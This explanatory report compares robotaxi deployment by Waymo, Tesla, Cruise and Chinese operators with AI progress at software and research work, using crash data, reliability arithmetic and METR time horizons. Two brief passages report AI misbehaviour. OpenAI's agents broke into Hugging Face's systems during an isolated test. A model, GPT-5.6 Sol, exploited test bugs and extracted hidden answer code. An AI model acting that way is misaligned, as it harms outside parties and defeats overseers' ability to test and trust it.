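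Tesla looks much stronger when measured by fleet size than by mileage. In June, Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026) put Tesla's fleet in the city at roughly 50 cars, against more than 250 for Waymo, and said that customers sometimes waited over half an hour. By 17 November, Tesla had 1,507 vehicles registered for driverless operation in Texas and Waymo had 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), though registered vehicles may not be in use. Just over half of the registered Teslas were Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. Cybercabs began carrying the public in Austin in September and in Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

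Tesla's supervised software works on almost any road, but when Tesla removed the supervisor, it had to shrink the operational design domain to selected parts of cities. The resulting service looks much like Waymo's. Tesla has said that customers' own cars might drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only in a network that Tesla manages and only where its robotaxis already operate.

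### Waymo's growth

Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. In October 2015, the month of Autopilot's release, a blind man named Steve Mahan rode alone through Austin in a Google prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. The ride demonstrated the capability, but deployment took another five years. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

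The first four rows below use the company's own announcements, and the last uses data from the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses driverless passenger services in the state.

| Date | Paid rides a week | Where |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | The same three cities |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | Those three and Austin |
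| March 2026 | 500,000 | Ten US cities |
| September 2026 | About 357,000 in California alone | 13 to 15 areas in the US |

The number of metropolitan areas depends on where one draws the boundaries. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) gives 13, but its Bloomberg table has 14 rows, and Herger notes that counting San José separately from San Francisco would make 15. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) also gives 14.

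Rides grew tenfold in the 22 months from May 2024 to March 2026. With steady growth, the doubling time would be

$$22 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 10} \approx 6.6 \text{ months}$$

Growth was far from steady, though. Going from 50,000 to 100,000 took about three months, while going from 250,000 to 500,000 took about eleven.

If Waymo's rides had kept doubling every 6.6 months after March 2026, they would have reached about 940,000 a week by September. Herger's estimate of 4 million a month, or about 920,000 a week, seems to match this, but his starting figure looks too high. He scaled up to the whole fleet from 1.4 million monthly rides in the Bay Area, while the regulator's data imply only about 1.3 million a month for all of California in July and August.

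The regulator's September figure allows a better estimate of Waymo's national ridership. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state that month, or about 357,000 a week. California had roughly 2,100 of Waymo's 3,800 cars. If the cars elsewhere were equally busy, Waymo gave about 640,000 rides a week nationally, and the doubling time for weekly rides since March was about 17 months. The true total may well be lower, because cars in newly opened cities probably carry fewer people. A total anywhere near 940,000 would be surprising.

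Growth has also slowed within California. September's rides were up 50% on a year earlier, a rate that doubles rides in about 20 months, but only about 8% above the weekly peak in April. Part of the slowdown may be temporary. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months, and rides fell in the meantime. It began gradually restoring freeway access at the end of July. California is also Waymo's most developed market after Phoenix, so growth there would probably slow before it did in the newer cities.

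Miles driven can be a misleading measure of growth in Waymo's ride service. In the third quarter, its cars drove 33.3 million miles in California, 18% more than in the second, while rides fell by 3%. The cars had no passenger for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1% (there is no separate figure for September). Human taxi drivers also travel empty between fares, but Hubbard suggests that Waymo added cars faster than customers, moved some to prepare for new areas, or positioned them badly while the freeway network was only partly open, though the data don't show which.

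Service area can mislead in the same way. The area in Waymo's California filing more than tripled, from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298, after the regulator approved an expansion in August. Hubbard calls this a statement of intent, since the filing doesn't show where the rides took place. Waymo has since extended its service to some of the added area. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes extensions in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area in one week of October.

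### Cruise's withdrawal

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was Waymo's main American rival until 2023 and had sold driverless rides in San Francisco since 2022. On 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. A Level 4 system should normally pull over after a crash, but the software had not detected that someone was underneath the car.

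California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the company had not initially shown it video of the dragging. Cruise then stopped its driverless rides across the country. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, and turned to driver assistance.

Milestones in automated driving can be reversed. In August 2023, two companies sold driverless rides in San Francisco, but by the end of October only one did. Cruise stopped even though its technology had not gotten worse in those weeks, because regulators, and later its parent company, lost confidence in Cruise's management.

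### The Chinese operators

Baidu's Apollo Go is the largest robotaxi service in China. Baidu (2026) reported 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter of 2026, or about 250,000 a week. That was more than double the rate a year earlier and perhaps half of Waymo's.

On the last evening of that quarter, a large part of Baidu's fleet in Wuhan stopped in the road. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* cites Chinese reports of more than 100 stalled cars, while 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) gives 80 to 100. The latter also reports several rear-end collisions and says some passengers were stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours because neither the emergency button nor the phone in the car brought effective help. Police reported no injuries.

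The same article attributes the failure to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which made each car stop as a precaution. Baidu had still not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). If the connection was the cause, stopping was a defensible choice for each car, but together the stopped cars blocked several main roads. Taxis with human drivers also break down, but a hundred of them don't do so at the same time. A draft national standard completed in June would require the software in the car to handle such a situation without remote help.

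China then stopped issuing new licences, people familiar with the decision told Bloomberg. Companies could not add robotaxis, start new tests or expand to new cities. The suspension also affected Baidu's competitors, although their existing services kept running. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China lifted the suspension in July. Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August, but only in outlying districts with simpler traffic.

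Baidu (2026) reported in its third-quarter results that Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October and had driven more than 390 million autonomous kilometres in total. Fully driverless rides in Shenzhen rose by about 170% in a quarter, but Baidu gives no total for rides in the robotaxi section, so it's hard to tell whether the service as a whole has recovered. Apollo Go's cars covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres worldwide during the quarter, while Waymo drove the equivalent of 54 million in California alone. The 30 cities also seem to include places such as London, where Apollo Go was only testing, so the count isn't comparable with Waymo's 14 cities.

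Pony.ai, another Chinese operator, had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aimed for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*. Its robotaxi revenue for the quarter rose by 165% to $17.8 million, which shows that customers will pay for driverless rides. But the company, which also runs self-driving lorries, made an operating loss of $68.7 million and has not yet shown that it can provide those rides at a profit.

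### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Most of the evidence that driverless taxis are safer than human drivers comes from Waymo, which has driven the furthest and publishes the most data. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), all Waymo employees, compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They based the human benchmark on police crash records from the areas where Waymo operates, giving more weight to the streets its cars use most and adjusting for unreported injury crashes.

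*Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024) used insurance claims instead. The lead author worked for the insurer Swiss Re, and several co-authors worked for Waymo. Waymo has since published figures for a longer distance, which NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) and BGR report.

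| Comparison | Waymo's driverless miles | Human benchmark | Reduction for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Lillo and colleagues | 25.3 million | Insurance claims over more than 200 billion miles | Property-damage claims 88%; bodily-injury claims 92% |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Police-reported crashes in the same areas | Serious-injury crashes 85%; injuries to pedestrians 92%, to cyclists 82%; injury crashes between vehicles at junctions 96% |
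| Waymo's figures to September 2025 | 127 million | Similar to Kusano and colleagues | Injury crashes 80%; serious-injury crashes 91%; pedestrian-injury crashes 92% |

It would take a serious flaw in the method to produce differences this large if Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers. Waymo must report its crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check much of the data. NPR says independent analyses from Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's claim. The two sources are not entirely separate, because Timothy B. Lee runs the newsletter and also wrote an Ars Technica review of Waymo's crashes in 2025.

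The exact percentages call for caution, partly because the average human driver includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A careful driver would do better than that benchmark. People also drive older cars with fewer safety features, which could explain some of the difference. But when Di Lillo and colleagues compared Waymo only with recent car models, the reductions barely changed, at 86% and 90%.

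A car with nobody inside cannot injure its own passengers, so a fleet that drives empty for nearly half its miles should have somewhat fewer injury crashes even if it drives no better. The empty miles can't explain the result for pedestrians, which is therefore perhaps the most convincing one in the table.

None of the comparisons provides much evidence about deaths. American traffic kills about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so 200 million miles of average human driving would cause 2.4 deaths on average, with about a 9% chance of none. Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. One or two deaths would raise that requirement considerably.

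Much less evidence exists for the other companies. Baidu (2026) reports about one airbag deployment per 14.4 million driverless kilometres, but gives no figure for human drivers on the same roads. Waymo's results may not hold for Apollo Go or Tesla, which use different software and sensors and drive on different streets.

### School buses

A low crash rate can also hide a specific failing. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a bus in this situation, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. By 1 December the Austin school district had recorded 20 violations since the start of the school year. In one, the car passed the bus moments after a pupil had crossed in front of the bus, while the pupil was still in the road. None of these incidents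 caused an injury, so they do not appear in the injury statistics.

Waymo said it had updated its software by 17 November. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were getting on and off buses until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law, and the company refused. In December Waymo filed a recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles. The cars stayed on the road, since a recall of this kind is a software update overseen by a regulator. BGR calls it Waymo's fourth recall in two years. The earlier ones followed collisions with a towed pickup truck, a utility pole, and gates and chains.

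The fix did not fully work. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. Even if that improvement holds, the problem probably lasted for months after the company first announced a solution.

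NHTSA is separately investigating a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents. The girl got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the car ahead. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but struck her with its front right side. She reported minor injuries. A human driver might also have hit her, but 17 mph may have been too fast beside a queue of cars at a school.

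### The work people still do

The Safety Board also examined a school-bus violation in Austin on 12 January, and its findings show how people and software share the work. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which was correct, and it sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

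This was remote assistance, so the car remained at Level 4, but a human made the judgement that mattered.

Such help is fairly rare. Hubbard reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops by Waymo cars in California in the third quarter, about four for every 100 rides, or one every 206 miles. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise's staff had to step in every 2.5 to 5 miles, although the two companies may have counted different things. Waymo's rate per mile did not fall from the previous quarter.

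The total is about 73 stops an hour. If each took five minutes, an average of about six people could handle them all for a fleet of more than 2,000 cars. This estimate ignores breaks, quiet spells and busy evenings, but it suggests that remote workers are unlikely to be secretly driving the cars. This arrangement uses far less labour than having one driver per taxi.

A company that needs very few remote helpers on average can still be badly short of them when something unusual happens across a whole city. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's software could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker. So many requests came in at once that replies were late and cars stood still in the road.

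Other work has to be done on site. Employees and contractors clean, charge and repair the cars, and fetch any that can't move. Waymo has paid delivery couriers in Atlanta to close doors that passengers left open, because a car can't leave with a door open. Before a service opens, people drive the streets to build a detailed map, and test drivers check how well the software handles those streets. After the Santa Monica crash, a remote worker called the emergency services and later told the car to move to the kerb.

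Waymo has automated the driving task as SAE defines it, on the roads and in the conditions it has chosen, along with most of the decisions to stop safely when something goes wrong. People still do the rest of a taxi driver's job, which includes making sense of unusual situations, looking after passengers and keeping the car in working order, but fewer of them are needed and they no longer work in the car. Tesla has done the same on a smaller scale and with a much shorter record, but the driving task still isn't automated for the millions of people who own a Tesla.

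The territory is also small. The operating areas in Bloomberg's September table total about 1,600 square miles, less than 0.05 percent of US land area. They include some of the country's busiest streets, so the share of taxi trips they could serve is far higher, but people still can't travel between most American towns in a driverless car.

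## Whether driving is a guide to other kinds of work

Automated driving took years to get from convincing demonstrations to a public service in parts of some cities. Whether AI will be as slow to take over office work, research or nursing depends on why driving took so long. Other jobs will probably see a similar delay if making any AI reliable takes that much effort, but the delay in driving is weak evidence about them if it was caused by something peculiar to cars and roads.

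### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI work from 2017 to 2022, thinks driving is a good guide to other kinds of work. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described riding around Palo Alto in about 2014 in a car from the Google project that became Waymo. The drive was perfect, and he thought a product was very close. Waymo's first public driverless service opened about six years later. Demonstrations go back to 1986, when a truck drove itself at Carnegie Mellon University.

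Karpathy calls this a "demo-to-product gap" and describes closing it as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, and one that works 99% of the time has two. He says each nine takes about the same amount of work. A product that may fail only once in a million attempts needs six nines, so a team whose prototype works 90% of the time has done about a sixth of the work, though a spectator might think it had nearly finished. He estimates that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there.

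This is one engineer's recollection, and he isn't sure how many nines it was, but it fits Timothy B. Lee's account of Waymo, whose software handled 99% of cases long before anyone could predict when it would handle 99.99%. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, Lee (2025) compared the AI industry's mood to the self-driving industry's in 2018. In May 2018, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 minivans for its driverless fleet. In 2026, Waymo had about 3,800 cars of all kinds.

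Karpathy expects long delays mainly where failures do serious harm, and he thinks this includes much professional programming. A mistake in a hobby project hardly matters, but a security hole in a large company's software could expose the personal details of hundreds of millions of people. Patel said that human drivers make a mistake about once in seven years, but that a coding agent would get through seven years' worth of work much sooner because it writes code constantly. Seven years is roughly 14,000 working hours. If a company ran 1,000 agents day and night, and each made one disastrous error per 14,000 hours, there would be a disaster about every 14 hours. Karpathy added that software engineering is in some ways a much harder problem than driving, because it involves a much wider range of tasks.

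Software mistakes can also do damage outside the company that makes the software. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during what was supposed to be an isolated cybersecurity test. OpenAI reports that its researchers' safety work grew significantly faster after it responded to the incident.

Karpathy also said that driving was far from finished. He would call it finished when people no longer needed a driving licence, and he suspected that remote staff did more of Waymo's driving than passengers realised. He admitted this was a guess, and the low rate of remote assistance in Waymo's 2026 figures suggests that he guessed too high. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, replied that Waymo already "works great" and that the costs would come down. He compared driverless cars to Covid-19 in January 2020,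 growing exponentially but still too rare for most people to notice. He cited a projection of perhaps 1.5 million Waymo rides a week by the end of 2026. The likely weekly total that September was less than half of that, so ridership was growing, but more slowly than projected.

### How small error rates add up

Some simple arithmetic shows why an AI that rarely makes mistakes can still fail at long tasks. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the AI gets each one right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing the task correctly is

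$$p^n$$

With 100 steps at 99% each, that is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so the AI fails nearly two times out of three.

| Success on each step | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps | Steps it can do with 80% success | Steps it can do with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | Almost 0% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

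Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, lets the AI do tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. If a team gains one nine a year, the length of task its AI can handle grows about tenfold every year, so progress can be fast even when nines come at a steady rate.

This allows a rough comparison between driving and software. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, puts the growth in the length of software tasks that AI can do at about 3 times a year before 2024 and about 10 times a year more recently. In the simple model, those rates are about half a nine a year and one nine a year. Karpathy's estimate of two or three nines in five years at Tesla is also about half a nine a year. AI's progress at software therefore seems to have been about as fast as Tesla's at driving before 2024, and to have since become about twice as fast. The comparison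 is loose because the software figures come from tests and the Tesla figure comes from memory.

The model also assumes that nobody notices a mistake before the end. Suppose the AI gets 99% of steps right on its first attempt, but tests its work after every step and so finds and fixes nine out of ten mistakes. The failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Testing adds a nine to the AI's reliability without improving its first attempts. Much of the disagreement about driving is over how often other kinds of work allow mistakes to be caught and fixed along the way.

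### Proving that a system is safe

Showing that a system is reliable is a separate task from making it reliable. Kalra and Paddock used the same kind of multiplication to calculate their figure of 275 million miles for RAND. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so the average risk of a death per mile was $F = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$. A fleet with the same risk would have a probability of $(1-F)^n$ of driving $n$ miles without a death.

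To claim with 95% confidence that a fleet is no more dangerous than human drivers, its makers need a deathless run so long that a fleet with the human death rate would manage it only 5% of the time:

$$(1-F)^n = 0.05$$

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show that their death rate is no worse than the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 400 years, because it would have to be involved in about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the models calling for billions of miles, including RAND's, used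 a bell curve that is inaccurate when there are few crashes. That objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without a bell curve.

Showing that a system matches humans takes much less evidence when the failure is common. Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show that it matches the human record, at the same confidence, with just under 4 million injury-free miles. This is why Waymo has good evidence on injuries but not yet on deaths.

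The same calculation works for any kind of job. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens at most once in $N$ attempts takes about $3N$ attempts without a failure. A software company that can accept one failure in a thousand tasks needs about 3,000 clean runs, and it could finish them in a day or so by running many copies of its agent at once. If it can accept only one failure in a million, it needs about three million. The company must be able to tell when a run has failed, and it should arguably restart the count whenever it changes the model. AI companies now replace their models every few months, so their products may never build up the kind of record that an old, unchanged machine has.

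### City by city

Some sceptics go further and argue from driving that AGI is not imminent. Driving is one narrow skill that most adults learn. Someone who learned to drive in Phoenix can drive in Boston the next day, yet Waymo still maps and tests each new area before it opens a service there, and nobody has built a Level 5 car. An AI that could do nearly any job should be able to drive fairly easily. If such an AI were only a few years away, the sceptics would expect driving to be solved already.

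They add that Tesla had close to ideal conditions for solving it. Its customers' cars could supply data from all kinds of roads, on a scale no other company could easily match. If large amounts of data were enough to produce general skill, Tesla should have been able to remove the driver everywhere at once, but its driverless service started in selected parts of a few cities.

This argument works only if driving is easier for machines than the other work AGI would have to do, and that may well be false. Operators also stay within areas they have tested partly because they would be held responsible for a crash, so the size of those areas doesn't directly measure what the software could do. A new method can also appear within a few years. Neural networks were a minor branch of AI in 2011 and dominated the field by 2023.

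Having to adapt a driving system to each new place is a limit, and firms may face a similar one when they move an AI system from one hospital or law office to the next. Waymo went from four cities to ten in the eleven months to March 2026, after taking more than three years to go from one to three, which suggests that the work per city is falling.

### Why driving may be unusual

Christiano lost a series of bets that driverless taxis would spread faster than they did, but in 2023 he still thought people were drawing too much from a single example. Even among human jobs, driving has a reputation for depending on vigilance. Most minutes at the wheel are easy, and the most important thing is to avoid mistakes in the few that are hard. A driver also makes a long series of quick decisions with no chance to check them, whereas a programmer can think for an hour, run the tests and throw away a bad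 attempt. In many jobs, exceptional moments matter for their potential gains, as when a scientist notices an odd result, and an AI that misses some of these moments is still useful.

His other reason was Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Machines often struggle with things people find easy, such as seeing and moving, and do well at things people find hard, such as chess. The usual explanation is that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without effort and underestimate how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is much newer, and people may not be very good at it. Christiano thought driving could easily be as hard to automate as engineering or science.

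Events since then support his view on this point. By late 2026 AI had apparently settled open problems in mathematics, while no car could drive everywhere that an ordinary motorist can. Anyone who thought driving was an easier problem that AI would have to solve first would have expected the opposite. This seriously weakens the sceptics' argument about AGI, though mathematics is unusually easy to check, so it isn't a fair sample of intellectual work.

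Christiano accepts part of Karpathy's lesson. He thinks there is a big gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" throughout machine learning, and that people who look only at test scores will underestimate it. But he disagrees that the need for reliability will hold back the automation of most jobs as much as it held back the automation of driving.

### Small computers and older designs

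A car's computer has to react within a fraction of a second, fit inside the vehicle and run on its battery. A chatbot can run on a much larger model in a data centre and take minutes to answer. Patel guessed that driving models had only tens of millions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while large language models have many billions. If AI improves mainly because models get larger, driving systems did not benefit from much of the progress of the past few years.

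Battery range probably limits a car's computer less than cost and memory do. In a rough calculation from 2023, Tesla's chip uses 36 watts, or 0.36 kilowatt-hours over ten hours of driving, which is less than 1% of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery. A chip that used ten times as much power would reduce the range by about 6.5%, which some buyers would accept, but a hundredfold increase would reduce it by 65%, which nobody would. Tesla's fourth-generation computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, which limits the size of the model however much data the company collects.

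But Tesla could run a larger model by putting much more expensive computers in a handful of test cars. If that solved driving, the company would have a strong reason to demonstrate it. It hasn't done so, which is some evidence that model size isn't the whole problem, although a company might not want to train a model it couldn't sell.

People have also said that driving systems were slow because they belonged to an older style of AI. Engineers built separate modules for recognising objects, predicting movements and choosing a path, then joined them with many hand-written rules, whereas a large language model is a single general system that learns from an enormous amount of data. This account of driving software was fair for most systems in 2020, but by 2026 it was badly out of date for Tesla. Version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which reached customers in 2024, replaced most of the hand-written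 driving code with a neural network trained on video of people driving. The Waymo engineer Vincent Vanhoucke said in early 2025 that the company hoped large models would help with rare events, but Waymo still relied on detailed maps and chosen streets.

Tesla's results after the change support both sides a little. The software improved enough for the company to remove the driver in some places, which it hadn't managed in the previous eight years, but not enough for a car to go anywhere unsupervised. Sensors may explain some of the remaining difficulty, since Tesla relies on cameras without the laser rangefinders that Waymo uses. On balance, the limit on model size is still a decent reason to expect faster progress outside cars, but the older design no longer is.

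### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to measure how long a task AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes how researchers timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempted each task about eight times. The researchers then fitted a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time a person needs. One way to write it is

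$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $b$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%. Extrapolating the curve through those two points gives about four minutes at 95% and about half a minute at 99%, though METR's suite of tasks could not measure these last two well. Someone with a driver's standard of reliability would care about the half-minute figure rather than the two-hour headline figure for the same model.

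GPT-5's published 50% horizon is about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If the model made mistakes at a constant rate and never recovered from them, the ratio would be about 3.1, as in the table of steps above. GPT-5 therefore fails more short tasks than a constant error rate would predict, or succeeds at more long ones. Probably some tasks are hard for it whatever their length, and it catches some of its mistakes on the others. Whatever the reason, multiplying error rates is too crude to forecast success at software work.

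METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is still about a tenfold increase each year. The commentary from early 2026 had expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, but so far it apparently hasn't.

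There are good reasons not to take "a week" too literally. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May that the suite then in use could not give reliable figures above 16 hours. The new suite has longer tasks, but METR estimated how long people would need for them, and any error in those estimates carries over into the horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already found that a horizon estimated from a model's overall score, without results for individual tasks, can be badly off when the horizon is far from the typical length of the tasks.

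Cheating makes the figures even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR said the resulting horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. This problem is probably worse for software than for driving, because a car can't pass a driving test by finding hidden answers.

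METR's new suite also includes work that depends on judgement, and the models did much worse at it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer has checked, but no computer can check whether a research direction was a wise choice.

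### Software work at OpenAI

OpenAI has published results from agents doing its researchers' own work, which avoids some of the problems with tests. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose as follows:

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains for seven months, and driving has seen nothing much like them. But the results are still far below METR's figures. If agents complete just under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon on OpenAI's real work is probably around three hours or a little less, far short of a 40-hour working week. Part of the difference from METR's figures comes from what each group counts as success and how it estimates human time. The rest looks like the gap Karpathy describes between a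 demonstration and a product.

Naam stresses this difference in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks tests favour tasks that are easy to score. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. That seems a strong reason not to read METR's horizon as the length of job a firm can hand over. It is weaker evidence about the long-run trend, because four months is short and one company's staff chose the tasks. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If the later tasks were harder, the figures understate the progress.

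The kind of work mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions, but only 29% of tasks building environments for training and testing models and 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models for users. That last kind is close to Karpathy's example of serious production software. The figures show that some kinds of software work are harder for agents than others, but they come from one company and can't show that Karpathy is right about the cause.

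OpenAI's researchers used these agents heavily despite the failures, whereas a taxi that completed only 46% of its trips would be of little use. When asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the researchers gave a median answer of 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

### Where the driving record applies

The cost of checking explains most of that difference. Suppose doing a task by hand takes one hour, checking the AI's attempt takes $c$ hours, and the AI succeeds with probability $p$. If a person redoes every failed task from scratch, the average time with AI is

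$$c + (1 - p)$$

and the AI saves time whenever $c$ is smaller than $p$. With a success rate of 46% and a check that takes 12 minutes, the average falls from 60 minutes to about 44. In a car with driver assistance, the person has to watch for the whole trip, so $c$ is already one hour and no success rate saves any time. The driver may be more comfortable, but the labour saving comes only when the company can remove the driver altogether, and by then the system needs most of its nines. Programmers get part of the benefit at every step along the way.

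Driving should be a good guide to work that happens in real time, where nobody can check an action before it takes effect and one mistake can do serious harm, but a poor guide to work where checking is quick and a failed attempt does little harm.

| Kind of work | Can someone check it before it takes effect? | How good a guide is driving? |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that lifts patients or operates on them | No | Good, and the problems with hardware may be worse |
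| Running a chemical plant | Only for slow decisions | Good |
| Software for banks and hospitals | Mostly, but tests miss some faults | Fair for unsupervised changes, poor for changes that people review |
| Internal tools, drafts and data analysis | Usually | Poor |
| Mathematical proofs in a formal language | Yes, by computer | Very poor |
| Choosing research directions | Not for months | Poor, because slow feedback is the obstacle |

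Speed of adoption is a separate matter from reliability. In the interview with Patel, Karpathy granted that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical. A firm can start another copy of a model almost at once, while Waymo has to buy another car and find somewhere to charge it. Karpathy also expects other AI systems to face the same social obstacles as driverless cars, such as insurance, legal responsibility and public hostility. Protesters in San Francisco found they could disable a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet, and he wonders what the equivalent will be for other AI systems.

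A job can also move from one row of the table to another. When a firm stops reviewing its agents' code because there is too much to read, nobody checks the work before it takes effect. The agents then need to be reliable without help, and the march of nines becomes a much better guide to how long that will take.

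## Whether stages arrive in order and on time

A staged timeline can be wrong about the order of its milestones or their dates. Driverless cars are a good test of both, because people have been forecasting them for over twenty years and many of the predicted dates have passed.

SAE has said from the start that its levels are not a timetable. SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014), a summary of the first edition, states that the levels "imply no particular order of market introduction". But it also lists "a step-wise progression through the levels" among the standard's aims, and SAE International's *J3016* (2021) still contains both ideas. They are compatible if the steps describe how much of the driver's role the system takes over, rather than when companies will sell it.

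Some milestones have a guaranteed order because reaching one means having reached the other. For example, Level 5 cannot arrive before a car that can drive itself in Phoenix, because a Level 5 car can drive itself everywhere. Levels 2, 3 and 4 have no such guaranteed order. A company can run Level 4 taxis without ever having sold a Level 3 car, as both Waymo and Tesla have done.

### Why Google gave up highway assistance

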